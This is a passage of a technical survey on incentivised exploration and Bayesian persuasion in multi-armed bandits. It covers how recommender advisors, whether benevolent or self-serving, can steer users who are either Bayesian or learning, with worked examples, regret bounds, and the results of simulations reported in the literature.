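Slivkins describes a general method for this, called hidden persuasion, which he developed with Mansour and Vasilis Syrgkanis. The advisor first looks at its information, such as the results of earlier rounds. With a small probability ε, it recommends the arm it wants the user to pull, chosen from this information by a rule called the target function. Otherwise, it recommends the arm that the information shows to be best for the user. The user hears only the name of the arm and can't tell how it was chosen.

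Let G be arm 2's expected lead over arm 1 given the advisor's information:

G = E[μ2 − μ1 | the advisor's information]

A user who knows the rule finds it best to follow every recommendation as long as

ε < (1/3) · E[G · 1{G>0}]

Here 1{G>0} equals 1 when G is positive and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is a third of arm 2's average lead, counting the lead as zero when arm 2 is behind or level.

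Only recommendations of arm 2 need checking. If hearing "arm 2" makes arm 2 look better than arm 1, then hearing "arm 1" must make it look worse, because the two cases average to a prior that favours arm 1. A recommendation of arm 2 is worth following if arm 2's lead, added up over all the cases in which the advisor recommends it, is positive. The honest recommendations contribute (1 − ε) · E[G · 1{G>0}], since they name arm 2 exactly when G is positive. The others do the most damage if the advisor names arm 2 whenever it is behind and never when it is ahead. Even then, the user should follow if

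(1 − ε) · E[G · 1{G>0}] + ε · E[G · 1{G<0}] > 0

Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simpler bound with the factor 1/3 guarantees this.

The running example fits this model if each arm's reward is drawn once and then stays fixed. Arm 1 then pays 1 in every round with probability 0.6 and otherwise never pays, and arm 2 does the same with probability 0.5. Once the first user has pulled arm 1, the advisor knows whether it pays. G is 0.5 with probability 0.4 and −0.5 with probability 0.6, so E[G · 1{G>0}] = 0.2. The simple bound allows ε up to 1/15, and the exact worst-case condition allows any ε below 0.4. An advisor that always names arm 2 in its own share of rounds can go up to 2/3, because arm 2 has the higher expected reward in some of those rounds.

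At ε = 2/3 the advisor is again using the best rule for a single choice, and the second user pulls arm 2 with probability 80%. At ε = 1/15 that probability is only 44%, compared with 40% under full disclosure. The simple bound covers every target function at once, but it leaves most of the possible influence unused.

### Repeating the method

When there are many rounds, the advisor first recommends arm 1 for a fixed number of rounds, N0. In each later round, with probability ε, it lets a bandit algorithm choose the arm to recommend. Otherwise it recommends the arm that looks best based on the first N0 rounds and the rounds in which the algorithm chose.

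The advisor needs to check the bound on ε only once, right after the first N0 rounds. E[G · 1{G>0}] never falls as results accumulate, because an advisor with more information can recognise at least as much of arm 2's advantage. So if the bound holds for the first user who hears a hidden recommendation, it holds for every later user.

A small ε makes learning slow. The algorithm gets about εT of the T rounds, and Slivkins shows that users' total regret is at most N0 plus 1/ε times the algorithm's regret over its rounds. If the algorithm's regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds it gets, this bound grows like √(T/ε). With ε = 1/15, that is nearly four times the regret the algorithm would have if users obeyed it in every round.

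### Arms that advice cannot reach

Until someone pulls arm 2, every result the advisor has comes from arm 1. If no run of results from arm 1 could make arm 2 look better, then no recommendation of arm 2 is credible, so nobody pulls it and the advisor is in the same position in the next round. Slivkins uses this argument to prove that an incentive-compatible rule can get arm 2 pulled only if some number of results from arm 1 could make arm 2 look better. The same condition is enough for hidden persuasion to work with some positive ε.

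For independent arms, the condition is that arm 1 might be worth less than arm 2's prior mean (Pr[μ1 < μ2⁰] > 0). A self-serving advisor faces the same limit. If the user's usual arm is certain to be worth at least 0.6 and the target arm has a prior mean of 0.5, the advisor has no influence unless it can learn about the target arm without relying on users' pulls.

### The price of incentives

Even when exploration is possible, it may take a very long time. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, study how much performance an advisor loses because users must want to follow its recommendations. One of their arguments gives a minimum number of rounds. Suppose the advisor wants to be certain that someone has tried arm 2 within T rounds. Recommendations of arm 2 must not cost users anything on average, in any round or in total. The plan that makes this easiest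 has users pull arm 2 only once if it is worse and in all T rounds if it is better. So T must be at least

E[amount by which arm 1 beats arm 2] / E[amount by which arm 2 beats arm 1]

with each amount counted as zero when the arm in question doesn't win. In the running example this ratio is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. If arm 2 had only a 1% chance of paying, it would be 0.594 / 0.004, and the advisor would need at least 149 users to be sure of a single trial.

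Sellke and Slivkins also show that Thompson sampling, which recommends each arm with the probability that it is the best one, becomes incentive-compatible once the advisor has enough results from every arm. The number needed depends on the prior and the number of arms but not on T, so the loss from collecting these results can be a one-off. After that, users willingly follow a standard algorithm, without the permanent slowdown that a small ε causes. If all arms have the same prior mean, the advisor can use Thompson sampling from the first round.

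Sellke and Slivkins's algorithm collects the initial results by exploring each new arm with a tiny probability at first, then multiplying that probability by a constant factor each phase. The probability can grow because results from the new arm make later recommendations of it more believable. The advisor must decide in advance when to switch to Thompson sampling, because users could otherwise infer something about the arms from the timing.

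The number of rounds needed typically grows polynomially with the number of arms but exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs. Users with firm opinions are therefore hard to steer, whether or not the advisor means well. A guarantee that takes effect after a fixed number of rounds is of little use if the advisor will never have that many users.

### The same tool for a self-serving advisor

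The bound on ε holds for any target function, so hidden persuasion works equally well for an advisor with its own interests. A well-meaning advisor uses its share of rounds to test arm 2 for the benefit of later users. A retailer that earns more from arm 2 can use the same share to sell it, long after learning that arm 2 is worse. In both cases, users reason the same way and conclude that following the recommendation is best. If the retailer's algorithm always picks arm 2, Slivkins's guarantee implies at least as many sales as there are rounds in which the algorithm gets to choose, which is about εT.

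In *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues, 2016), the advisor's payoff in each round can be any function, with values between 0 and 1, of the options users choose and the unknown state that determines their rewards. Users know this function, which stays the same in every round. The advisor might care about the users' total reward or about the worst-off user in each round. Mansour and colleagues also explicitly allow an advisor that wants to minimise users' total reward.

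The advisor first gets users to try every option that an incentive-compatible rule could get them to try, then uses the best incentive-compatible rule given what it has learned. Its shortfall is the gap between its total payoff and what it would earn if every round went as well as the best round achievable under any such rule. When rewards don't vary from pull to pull, the shortfall stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. With noisy rewards it grows like log T, measured against only those rules that give users at least a small strict reason to follow them. An advisor whose interests conflict with users' can therefore learn about the arms and exploit what it learns with almost no long-run loss of payoff.

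The advisor also has its own reason to explore. Mansour and colleagues prove that better information never lowers the most an advisor can earn in a round. An advisor selling arm 2, for example, benefits from knowing when arm 1 is bad, because those cases make its recommendations credible.

The harm an advisor can do depends on whether users affect one another. With one user per round, users still can't lose on average by listening. That protection can fail when several users choose at once, as when a navigation app sends many drivers through the same streets. A driver who ignores the app can't make the others ignore it, so ignoring it doesn't restore the traffic there would have been without the app. Mansour and colleagues note that an advisor may then be able to push average welfare well below what it would have been in the worst equilibrium without the advisor.

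### The running example when the advisor has learned both arms

The next figures are a new calculation, not a published result. Suppose the advisor in the running example has found out whether each arm pays, while each new user knows only the prior odds and the advisor's rule.

When only arm 2 gives a reward, which has probability 0.2, recommending it raises the user's reward from 0 to 1. This expected gain of 0.2 lets the advisor also recommend arm 2 two times in three when only arm 1 gives a reward, which has probability 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, which cancels the gain, so the user still has no reason to reject the recommendation. When both arms give a reward or neither does, the choice doesn't affect the user's reward, so the advisor always recommends arm 2.

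| Which arms pay | Probability | Share of users told to pull arm 2 | Reward with this advisor | Reward with a benevolent advisor | Reward without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3 | all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only arm 1 | 0.3 | two in three | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Only arm 2 | 0.2 | all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.2 | all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 90% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Users pull arm 2 with probability 90%, compared with 80% when the advisor knew only about arm 1. They average 0.6, as they would without any advice, while a benevolent advisor with the same knowledge would give them 0.8. (As before, this assumes that an indifferent user does what the advisor prefers.)

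The advisor needs only a few users to get this far. The first user pulls arm 1, and the advisor sees whether it pays. The second follows the best rule for a single choice and pulls arm 2 with probability 80%. This leaves a 20% chance that arm 2 is still untested, which happens only when arm 1 pays.

For the third user, the advisor recommends arm 2 in every untested case. Arm 2 gives a reward in half of them, so this lowers the user's average reward by 0.1. Recommending arm 2 when the advisor knows that only arm 2 gives a reward raises the average by 0.2. The advisor can therefore also recommend arm 2 in some cases where it knows that only arm 1 gives a reward, until these lower the average by the remaining 0.1. As a result, the third user pulls arm 2 with probability 90%, and from the fourth user on, the advisor is certain about both arms. Compared with getting 90% from the first round, the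 advisor loses 0.9 pulls on the first user and 0.1 on the second, or one pull in total. Over 1,000 users, its influence is just under 90%.

### Why the influence does not fade

Each new user starts from the prior because they have seen none of the earlier rewards. Whether they are the fourth user or the millionth, anyone who hears "arm 2" under the advisor's rule concludes that each arm has a 5/9 chance of giving a reward, and is just willing to follow the recommendation.

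This makes the guarantee for Bayesian users weaker than it looks. When the arms' payoffs change from round to round, good and bad recommendations balance out over time. Here the payoffs are drawn once at random, so good and bad recommendations balance out only across the payoffs that could have been drawn. If only arm 1 gives a payoff, each user is right to follow the advisor given what they know, but users average 1/3 in every round, and two in three get nothing for as long as users arrive. Each would have received 1 by ignoring the advisor.

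The advisor's influence depends on users not talking to each other. If a user who pulled arm 2 and got no reward could tell the next user, the next user would choose arm 1. Slivkins notes that researchers have extended the model to cases where some information unavoidably leaks between users.

### Showing reviews instead of giving recommendations

The results so far require users who know the advisor's rule, believe that the advisor follows it, and can work out what a recommendation alone implies. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, object that users must either trust that the rule is incentive-compatible or verify it, which requires detailed knowledge of the algorithm and sophisticated reasoning. People may also dislike advice without evidence, or the thought of being picked to test something.

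In their model, the advisor makes no recommendations and shows each user the choices and rewards of some earlier users. It decides who sees whom before the first round, so it can't select reviews that favour one arm. Anyone who sees a user's result also sees everything that user saw, so they don't have to guess why that user chose an arm. Users can then take the data at face value. The model only requires their estimate of each arm's average reward to be accurate within a margin that shrinks as the number of reviews grows. Users can be optimistic or pessimistic, and can start with strong opinions as long as enough data overrides them.

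The simplest design divides early users into many small focus groups. Each member sees only the earlier results from their own group. By chance, an arm does badly in some groups and their members try another, so every arm gets tried somewhere. All later users see all earlier results. This design has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For two arms, the design can be improved by adding a middle layer of users who each see the results of several groups. If the groups disagree because the arms are close, these users split between the arms and produce more data, but if the difference is clear, they all choose the better arm. This lowers the regret to order T^(4/7). For a million users, that is about 2,700 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A more elaborate version with many layers reaches √T, about the best possible rate.

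The groups must stay separate. If everyone can see the first few users, perhaps because they are celebrities, there is a lasting chance that all later users herd on the worse arm. In simulations by Immorlica and colleagues, the loss from relying on voluntary exploration rose quickly as users' initial opinions became stronger, in line with Sellke and Slivkins's result.

These restrictions take away most of a self-serving advisor's power to steer. It can no longer base its message on which arm turned out better, which is how it reached 90% in the running example. It still controls how much each user sees, so it could keep users poorly informed or let an early chance result mislead later users. Immorlica and colleagues point out that a platform could use its data for an objective that conflicts with its users' interests. To do so through advice, however, it would have to start choosing what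 to tell users based on the results.

### Users with different needs

Real users want different things, which affects what the advisor can learn from their rewards. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two types of user and two possible states of the world. The familiar arm gives a reward of 3 to one type and 2 to the other, and the state determines which type gets more. An advisor that knows the user's type can tell the state from a single reward and then recommend the other arm to the type that would get 4 from it. If users keep their types private, a reward of 3 is equally likely in both states, so the advisor learns nothing and nobody ever tries the other arm.

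If the advisor knows users' types, more variety among users can only enlarge the set of arms it can get them to explore, but if it doesn't, more variety may shrink that set. The first result still holds if users reveal their type only after the recommendation, for instance in a survey, though exploration then takes much longer.

*Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates* (Li, Cheng and Dai, 2024; presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) covers users who each arrive with a list of characteristics, such as a patient's medical details, so the best arm can change from one user to the next. The advisor first collects a minimum number of results for every arm, mixing trials of new arms with recommendations that users already have good reason to follow. It then usually recommends the arm with the best prediction, and recommends the others less often the worse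 their predictions are. With K arms and d characteristics, regret in this second stage grows like √(KdT), up to logarithmic factors. The number of initial results required per arm grows with K³, which would be impractical for a large catalogue.

They tested the method on the records of 5,528 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely. The simulated clinicians initially favoured a medium dose, which was right for 60% of patients. The algorithm chose correctly for about 65%. It found the right dose for half of the patients who needed a low dose but only 5% of those who needed a high one, and it gave the wrong dose to 16% of those who needed a medium one.

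Li and colleagues make two assumptions that ease the advisor's task. One is that users' prior beliefs become less firm over time. This removes part of the difficulty, because firm beliefs are the main obstacle in Sellke and Slivkins's analysis. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if beliefs stay firm, the first stage has to be longer or users have to tolerate larger losses.

The other is an incentive budget, which is how much expected loss a user will accept to follow a recommendation. It lets a well-meaning advisor start the second stage sooner. But in the warfarin test, the largest of three budgets led to wrong doses for more than 40% of patients, which was worse than giving everyone the medium dose.

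A self-serving advisor can exploit the same tolerance. In the running example with both arms known, users who accept an expected loss of 0.05 pull arm 2 about 95% of the time and earn 0.55 on average, less than they would earn by ignoring the advisor. If they accept a loss of 0.1, the advisor can recommend arm 2 to everyone in every round, and users earn 0.5 on average.

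## A returning user who learns what each recommendation is worth

In incentivised exploration, an advisor can mislead a stream of users indefinitely because none of them sees what the others earned. But a user who returns every round can track what they earned after each recommendation. If arm 2 keeps failing when the advisor recommends it, the user can stop pulling it, even if they know nothing about the advisor's rule, the prior odds or what the advisor wants.

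Lin and Chen model this user as a contextual bandit learner. In each round, the advisor chooses a rule for sending messages. The rule can change from round to round, and the user never sees it. The advisor then learns the state (in the running example, whether arm 1 is about to pay) and sends a message. The user picks an arm based only on the message and past results, and both sides collect their payoffs. The message is the context, so the user in effect plays a separate bandit problem for each message. In the example, they keep one record for rounds when they heard "arm 1" and another for rounds when they heard "arm 2".

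This user learns what each recommendation means only from experience. If an advisor said "arm 2" exactly when arm 1 was about to give a reward, the user would learn to respond by pulling arm 1.

### Contextual regret and swap regret

Plain regret compares the user with the best single arm. That is too low a standard for someone who receives messages, because a good response to one message can be a bad response to another. Contextual regret compares the user with the best fixed rule d that assigns an arm to each message. If s_t is the message in round t, a_t the arm the user pulls and r_t(a) what arm a pays or would have paid in that round, then

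CReg(T) = max over d of E[ Σ_t ( r_t(d(s_t)) − r_t(a_t) ) ]

One such rule picks the same arm whatever the message, which amounts to ignoring the advisor. A user with low contextual regret therefore earns at least about as much as they would have by ignoring it. In the running example that is 0.6 per round, the same minimum that a Bayesian user is guaranteed. The learner doesn't need to know the advisor's rule or the prior, and the guarantee covers their own rounds, whereas in incentivised exploration the guarantee for one-time users holds only on average, so all of them could end up worse off.

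Contextual swap regret allows the comparison rule to depend on the arm the user actually pulled as well:

CSReg(T) = max over d of E[ Σ_t ( r_t(d(s_t, a_t)) − r_t(a_t) ) ]

Swap regret counts mistakes such as "whenever I heard message 1 and pulled arm 3, I should have pulled arm 2". Since d can ignore a_t, swap regret is never lower than contextual regret, so low swap regret is harder to achieve.

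A user can reach either target by running a separate copy of an ordinary algorithm for each message. With K arms and S messages, copies of a good algorithm of the Exp3 type keep contextual regret to order √(KST). For swap regret, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to combine ordinary learners, one for each arm. Learner i looks for a better arm in the rounds when the user would pull arm i. The user sets the probabilities so that consulting learner i is as likely as pulling arm i, so learner i's regret covers swaps from arm i to another arm. The best method of this type has contextual swap regret of order K√(ST). For three arms, two messages and a million rounds, the two bounds are about 2,400 and 4,200, ignoring constants, so the stronger protection less than doubles the bound.

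UCB and Thompson sampling also achieve low contextual regret if the user runs a separate copy for each message and the advisor keeps to one rule. Each arm's rewards after a given message then come from a fixed distribution, as these algorithms assume. If the advisor changes its rule partway through, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Why persuasion and cheap talk coincide

A user who never sees the advisor's rule for choosing messages can't tell whether the advisor has committed to it or picks each message after learning the state, so the user responds the same way in both cases. Bayesian persuasion, where the advisor commits, and cheap talk, where it doesn't, are therefore the same problem when the user is a learner.

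A one-time user in the running example ignores cheap talk because the advisor would always send whichever message works best. With a learner, the advisor can still win a pull today by saying "arm 2" when arm 1 is good. But if the user tries arm 1 anyway in such a round, arm 1 will look better to them under the message "arm 2". If the advisor does this too often, the user will stop following the message. The prospect of losing later pulls makes the advisor's messages credible, as commitment does in Bayesian persuasion.

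Best and Quigley's long-lived advisor also had future payoffs at stake, but it usually could not earn the persuasion value because its users know what it wants and consider what it would gain by misleading them in the current round. A learner doesn't consider this and relies on running totals, which work much like the coarse summary records that Best and Quigley found could support persuasion.

### What a fixed rule guarantees the advisor

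Lin and Chen show that an advisor can use a single fixed rule to get close to the persuasion value U* against any user with low contextual regret. The advisor has to know a bound on the user's regret but doesn't need to know which algorithm the user runs.

In the running example, U* is 0.8, and the advisor's best rule for a Bayesian user is to recommend arm 2 with probability q = 2/3 when arm 1 is good. This rule leaves the user indifferent between the arms after a recommendation of arm 2, so a learner could pull arm 1 every time without regret, and the advisor would earn nothing. To prevent this, the advisor has to make following the recommendation strictly better for the user.

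Suppose the advisor lowers q to 0.6. It then recommends arm 2 in 76% of rounds. Averaged over all rounds, a user who always follows this recommendation earns 0.02 more per round than one who always pulls arm 1 instead. A user whose regret averages 0.001 per round can therefore disobey at most one in twenty of these recommendations, which is 3.8% of all rounds. That user pulls arm 2 in at least 72.2% of rounds.

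No other q guarantees more at that level of regret. Write δ for regret per round and x for the distance of q below 2/3. A larger x costs the advisor 0.6x because it recommends arm 2 less often, while a smaller x lets the user disobey in up to about 2.7δ/x of rounds. The two losses balance when x is about 2.1√δ, and together they come to about 2.5√δ. That is where the square root in Lin and Chen's general result comes from:

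advisor's average payoff ≥ U* − (constant) × √(CReg(T)/T)

Their proof has two steps. First, if the advisor keeps to one rule, T rounds with a learner are equivalent to a single round with a user who chooses at random. The chance that this user pulls an arm after a message equals the share of rounds with that message in which the learner pulled it, and the user's expected loss from imperfect choices equals the learner's regret per round. Second, Lin and Chen make the rule robust to small mistakes by shifting the belief behind each message slightly towards one at which the intended arm is clearly the best. In the running example, lowering q to 0.6 lowers the chance that arm 1 is good after "arm 2" from 50% to 47%. The shift is possible only if every arm is strictly best under some belief, which they assume.

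For persuasion problems, the constant is

4B · √((1 + 2/p₀) / G)

where B is the largest payoff the advisor can gain or lose, p₀ is the probability of the rarest state, and G is the lead that the advisor could give any arm by choosing the most favourable belief. In the running example, these are 1, 0.4 and 0.5. With δ = 0.001, the general bound guarantees the advisor only 0.36, half of what the direct calculation gives, so it is better as a statement about growth rates than as a forecast.

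The square root itself is unavoidable. Lin and Chen show this with a problem that has the same structure as the prosecutor and the judge. If 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge's average regret is 0.001, the conviction rate that the prosecutor can guarantee falls from 60% to about 55%. An advisor that adapts its rule as it goes can't avoid this kind of loss either. For any strategy the advisor uses, Lin and Chen construct a low-regret learning algorithm that makes the small mistakes that hurt that advisor most. An ordinary learner's mistakes aren't chosen to hurt the advisor, so they would probably do less damage.

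How a user's mistakes are spread across rounds also affects how easily the advisor can steer them. Some users never learn but apply Bayes' rule slightly wrongly, so that each of their choices is at most 0.001 worse than the best response to that message. They follow every recommendation that is worth more than 0.001 to them, so the advisor can keep q very close to 2/3 and earn 0.798. The learner is harder to steer because they can choose almost perfectly in most rounds and incur all their regret by refusing arm 2.

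These guarantees require many rounds. With two arms and two messages, the bound on regret is about 2√T, ignoring constants, so δ falls to 0.001 only after about four million rounds. After 10,000 rounds, δ is 0.02, and the advisor can guarantee only that arm 2 is pulled 48% of the time.

### A ceiling for users without swap regret

A user with low swap regret also puts a limit on the advisor from above. Lin and Chen prove that no strategy earns more than

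U* + (constant) × CSReg(T)/T

The advisor may change its rule every round, know the user's algorithm, and see the probabilities with which the user is about to choose. These advantages help the advisor by at most the second term, which vanishes as the user's average swap regret goes to zero.

To see why, we can label each round with the message and the arm the user pulled, then average the belief about the state over all rounds with the same label. These averages, weighted by how often each label occurs, add up to the prior, so they are Bayes plausible. The result from Bayesian persuasion then implies that some one-shot rule would produce exactly these beliefs by sending the label as its message. Low swap regret means that in the rounds with a given label, no other arm would have done much better than the one the user pulled. The whole history, however erratic, therefore looks like one round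 in which a nearly optimal user responds to a fixed rule, and the advisor can't earn much more than U* in such a round.

In the running example, the ceiling on arm 2's share of pulls is 0.8 + 2δ, where δ is now swap regret per round. With δ = 0.001, the user pulls arm 2 between 72.2% and 80.2% of the time if the advisor plays well. Without the advisor, a good learner would almost never pull arm 2 in the long run, so the advisor causes nearly all of these pulls.

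The result assumes that the user has no private information. It can fail if the user knows something about their own payoffs that the advisor doesn't.

### Learners that an advisor can exploit

Low contextual regret alone doesn't imply the ceiling. Many standard algorithms, including exponential weights and Exp3, are mean-based. A user running one compares, for each message, the total reward each arm has given, or would have given, in all past rounds with that message. If one arm's total is more than γT below another's, the user pulls it with probability less than γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. Old results count as much as recent ones, so an advisor can build up an arm's total early and take advantage of it later.

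The idea comes from work on auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2018) studied a seller who offers an item in every round to a buyer whose valuation changes each time. The buyer uses a learning algorithm to choose bids. If the algorithm is mean-based, the seller can collect revenue arbitrarily close to the buyer's entire expected value for the items. To do this, the seller first lets the buyer profit from high bids and later charges more for them, while the good early record keeps the buyer bidding high. The paper also gives a learning algorithm against which the seller can do no better than set the best fixed price in every round.

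Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extended this to general two-player games in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. Their benchmark is what a player would earn if it committed to a strategy and the opponent responded optimally. A player can earn at least about that much against a learner with low regret, under mild conditions. It can't earn noticeably more against a learner with low swap regret, but it sometimes can against a mean-based learner with three or more options. Lin and Chen showed that the same pattern holds when one side has private information and sends messages, and worked out how fast the gaps shrink.

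The trick needs at least three arms. With two, replacing arm 1 by arm 2 wherever the user pulled arm 1 gives the same choices as always pulling arm 2, so swap regret for each message is at most twice the ordinary regret. In the running example, the advisor therefore can't push a user who runs Exp3 separately for each message noticeably above 80%.

### Teaching two signals and then switching them

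Lin and Chen's example has three arms, called L, M and R, and two equally likely states, A and B. The advisor sees the state before each round.

| | Arm L | Arm M | Arm R |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's reward in state A | 0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| User's reward in state B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advisor's payoff in state A | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Advisor's payoff in state B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One entry here differs from Lin and Chen's table. In both the preprint and the conference version, their table has the advisor losing 2 when the user pulls M in state A. This must be a misprint, since their proof counts that outcome as 0, and a loss of 2 would wipe out the advisor's whole gain.

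The advisor wants the user to pull R in state B. A user who thinks B is more likely than A pulls M instead, which earns the advisor nothing. Otherwise the user may pull R, but R then earns the advisor at most zero on average. So no rule earns the advisor more than zero on average from a user who responds optimally, and U* is 0.

Now suppose there are 4,000 rounds, and the user always pulls the arm with the highest total for the current message. In the first half, the advisor sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B. In the second half, it does the reverse.

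| Half | Message | State | Rounds | What the user pulls | User earns | Advisor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | A | 1,000 | L | 10 | 0 |
| First | 2 | B | 1,000 | M | 1,000 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | B | 1,000 | L 10 times, then R 990 times | −10 | 1,980 |
| Second | 2 | A | 1,000 | M | −1,000 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4,000 | | 0 | 1,980 |

At the switch, L has a total of 10 under message 1 and loses it in ten rounds. M would now be the right response, but its total from the first half is −1,000, and it needs another thousand rounds to get back to 0. R's total is 0, so the user pulls R in 990 rounds, all of them in state B. Under message 2, M starts the second half with a total of 1,000 and loses 1 in every round. Its total stays the highest until the end, so the user keeps pulling M and loses everything it earned in the first half.

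The advisor earns 1,980, or 0.495 per round, in a problem where the persuasion value is zero. Over the whole game, the advisor sends message 1 equally often in each state, so R looks like a reasonable response to it. But the user pulls R only in the half of those rounds when R benefits the advisor.

The user's contextual regret over all 4,000 rounds is 0, because they earned 0 and no fixed response to either message would have earned more. This measure therefore does not show that anything is wrong. The swap regret is 990, because the user would have gained 1 in each of the 990 rounds when they pulled R by pulling M instead. The user is no worse off than they would have been alone, since always pulling R also earns 0, but they missed the 2,020 they would have earned if the advisor's messages had been honest throughout.

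Real mean-based algorithms switch between arms less sharply. With exponential weights, L's lead of 10 would barely affect the user's choices over so few rounds, so the user would often pull R in state A, and the advisor would lose 2 each time. The advisor does better in a problem where L has a higher payoff. The estimates below are new calculations for a user who sees after each round what payoff every arm would have given, and who learns at speed η = 1/√T. If L's payoff in state A is 0.2, the advisor earns a little over a quarter per round over 4,000 rounds. If that payoff is 0.1, the advisor earns about 0.43 per round over a million rounds. U* is still zero in both cases. The method therefore works on a standard algorithm, but the advisor earns nothing during the half of the rounds in which it builds up trust.

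The advisor also needs to know how the user learns. The same switch would gain it very little from a user with low swap regret, because that user would start pulling M under message 1 well before the end.

### Simulations in which both sides learn

Lin and Chen's advisor knows the user's payoffs and the odds of each state, but the advisor that Sreenivas and Larson simulated has to learn which messages work while the user learns how to respond. Sreenivas and Larson's setting is better for the user in one respect, because the advisor announces its rule and keeps to it for 50 rounds at a time.

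The advisor is a professor who writes letters about students, one in three of whom is strong. The user is a recruiter who gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. The professor earns 1 for every hire. If the letters were honest, each would earn an average of 1/3 per student. The professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which earns the professor an average of 2/3 per student and the recruiter 0.

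The professor and the recruiter both use a version of UCB that gives old results less weight. Each of the professor's arms is a rule that sets the chances of recommending a strong student (0%, 50% or 100%) and a weak one (in steps of 5 percentage points). The recruiter has two arms, hiring and not hiring, and sees both the letter and the rule behind it. Sreenivas and Larson ran 100 trials of 200,000 interactions each.

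The professor soon settled on two rules. The first is to recommend all strong students and 45% of weak ones, just below the 50% at which the recruiter becomes indifferent. The second is to recommend no strong students and 55% of weak ones. This is the first rule with the messages reversed, and the recruiter learned to treat a letter without a recommendation as the favorable one.

The professor earned 0.54 on average and the recruiter 0.06. If the recruiter had always responded optimally to the 45% rule, the professor would have earned 0.63 and the recruiter 0.03, so the professor lost some of its potential payoff while the two were learning. It still earned far more than the 0.33 from honest letters. When the rules came in steps of 2 percentage points instead of 5, the professor had 153 rules to try and its average fell to 0.45, because an advisor that is still learning loses payoff to its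 own exploration as well as the learner's.

The signal switch would not work on this recruiter, who keeps a separate record for each announced rule, so trust earned under one rule doesn't carry over to another. The simulations show that learners can reach something close to Bayesian persuasion when the rule is public, but don't cover hidden rules.

Sreenivas and Larson then let the professor demand a share of the recruiter's rewards in return for letters, which the recruiter could refuse. The professor's average rose only to 0.55, and the recruiter's fell to 0.02, because the best rule already leaves the recruiter with almost nothing to take. A share of the rewards also couldn't make honesty worthwhile. Even if the professor took everything the recruiter earned from honest letters, it would get 2/3, no more than it gets from its best rule without payment. The small increase is hard to interpret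 because the paper gives the professor 108 options, while the grid it describes has 378.

Payments mattered more in a second experiment, in which the user collects apples on a grid of 100 cells and sees either about 10% or about 50% of the grid. The advisor sees the whole grid and suggests each move. It decides how often to suggest the move that is best for the user instead of the one best for itself. When contracts are available, it also decides what share of the user's reward to demand. The user learns when to follow the suggestions through a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Scores are averages per episode, and the user's score without a contract is about 21 below the number of apples collected.

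| What the advisor values | Share of grid the user sees | User alone | User, free advice | User, contracts | Advisor, free advice | Advisor, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples and diamonds equally | 10% | −20.8 | 33.2 | 5.5 | 49.5 | 69.3 |
| Apples and diamonds equally | 50% | 11.7 | 46.6 | 20.8 | 32.2 | 56.7 |
| Only diamonds | 10% | −20.8 | −6.3 | −3.4 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Only diamonds | 50% | 11.7 | 35.3 | 20.2 | −3.4 | 6.5 |

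Free advice helped the user in all four cases, even when the advisor cared only about diamonds. With that advisor, a user with a narrow view collected 15 apples and 68 diamonds, though the diamonds were worthless to them. With a wider view, the user collected 57 apples and 18 diamonds. Advice helped partly because the user searched badly alone, wandering at random whenever no apple was in sight. A more systematic search raised the scores without advice to −11.1 and 22.3, so advice made less of a difference.

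Contracts made the advice more honest when interests partly overlapped. An advisor that valued both objects equally steered a user with a narrow view to 45 diamonds when the advice was free, and to 23 when a contract let it take a share of the apples. But it took at least 80% of the user's reward, so the user ended up with much less despite collecting more apples. A user with a wider view could manage better without the advisor, and the advisor usually took 60%.

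The advisor didn't always gain from being able to charge. When it wanted only diamonds and the user had a narrow view, its score fell from 47.7 to 34.8, even though it could have set the price at zero. This is probably because it had to learn which of 36 combinations of honesty and price worked best while the user was still learning which ones to accept.

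## Control over which options the user tries, sees and comes to like

A user who learns well can hold the advisor in the running example to about 80% because they are free to pull arm 1 in any round and see its payoff. Many platforms don't give users that freedom, because the platform decides which options to offer, how often and in what order. These choices can steer users whether or not they believe what the platform tells them. Over time, what a platform offers may also change what its users enjoy.

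### A user who can only accept or reject

Yao and colleagues describe a user who cannot choose an arm unprompted. In each round the system recommends one arm, and the user either pulls it or lets the round pass. For each arm i, the user keeps an average reward and a confidence interval around it:

average_i ± √(2α log(ρn) / n_i)

Here n_i is the number of times the user has accepted arm i, n is the total number of recommendations accepted, and α and ρ describe how cautious the user is about drawing conclusions. With α = ρ = 1, the intervals are those of a standard UCB player. The user rejects an arm only if its whole interval lies below the interval of some other arm. Yao and colleagues call this an explorative user, because the user tries any arm that isn't clearly worse than another. The system sees whether the user accepts each recommendation but never sees the rewards.

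A system designed to find the user's best arm has to rely on the user's judgement, which is poor at first. With K arms and α = ρ = 1, the chance that one of the user's intervals misses the true mean is at most about 2K/n. To identify the best arm with probability 1 − δ, the system therefore waits until the user has accepted about 2K/δ recommendations. It then recommends the arm with the fewest acceptances each time and drops an arm the first time the user rejects it, until one arm is left.

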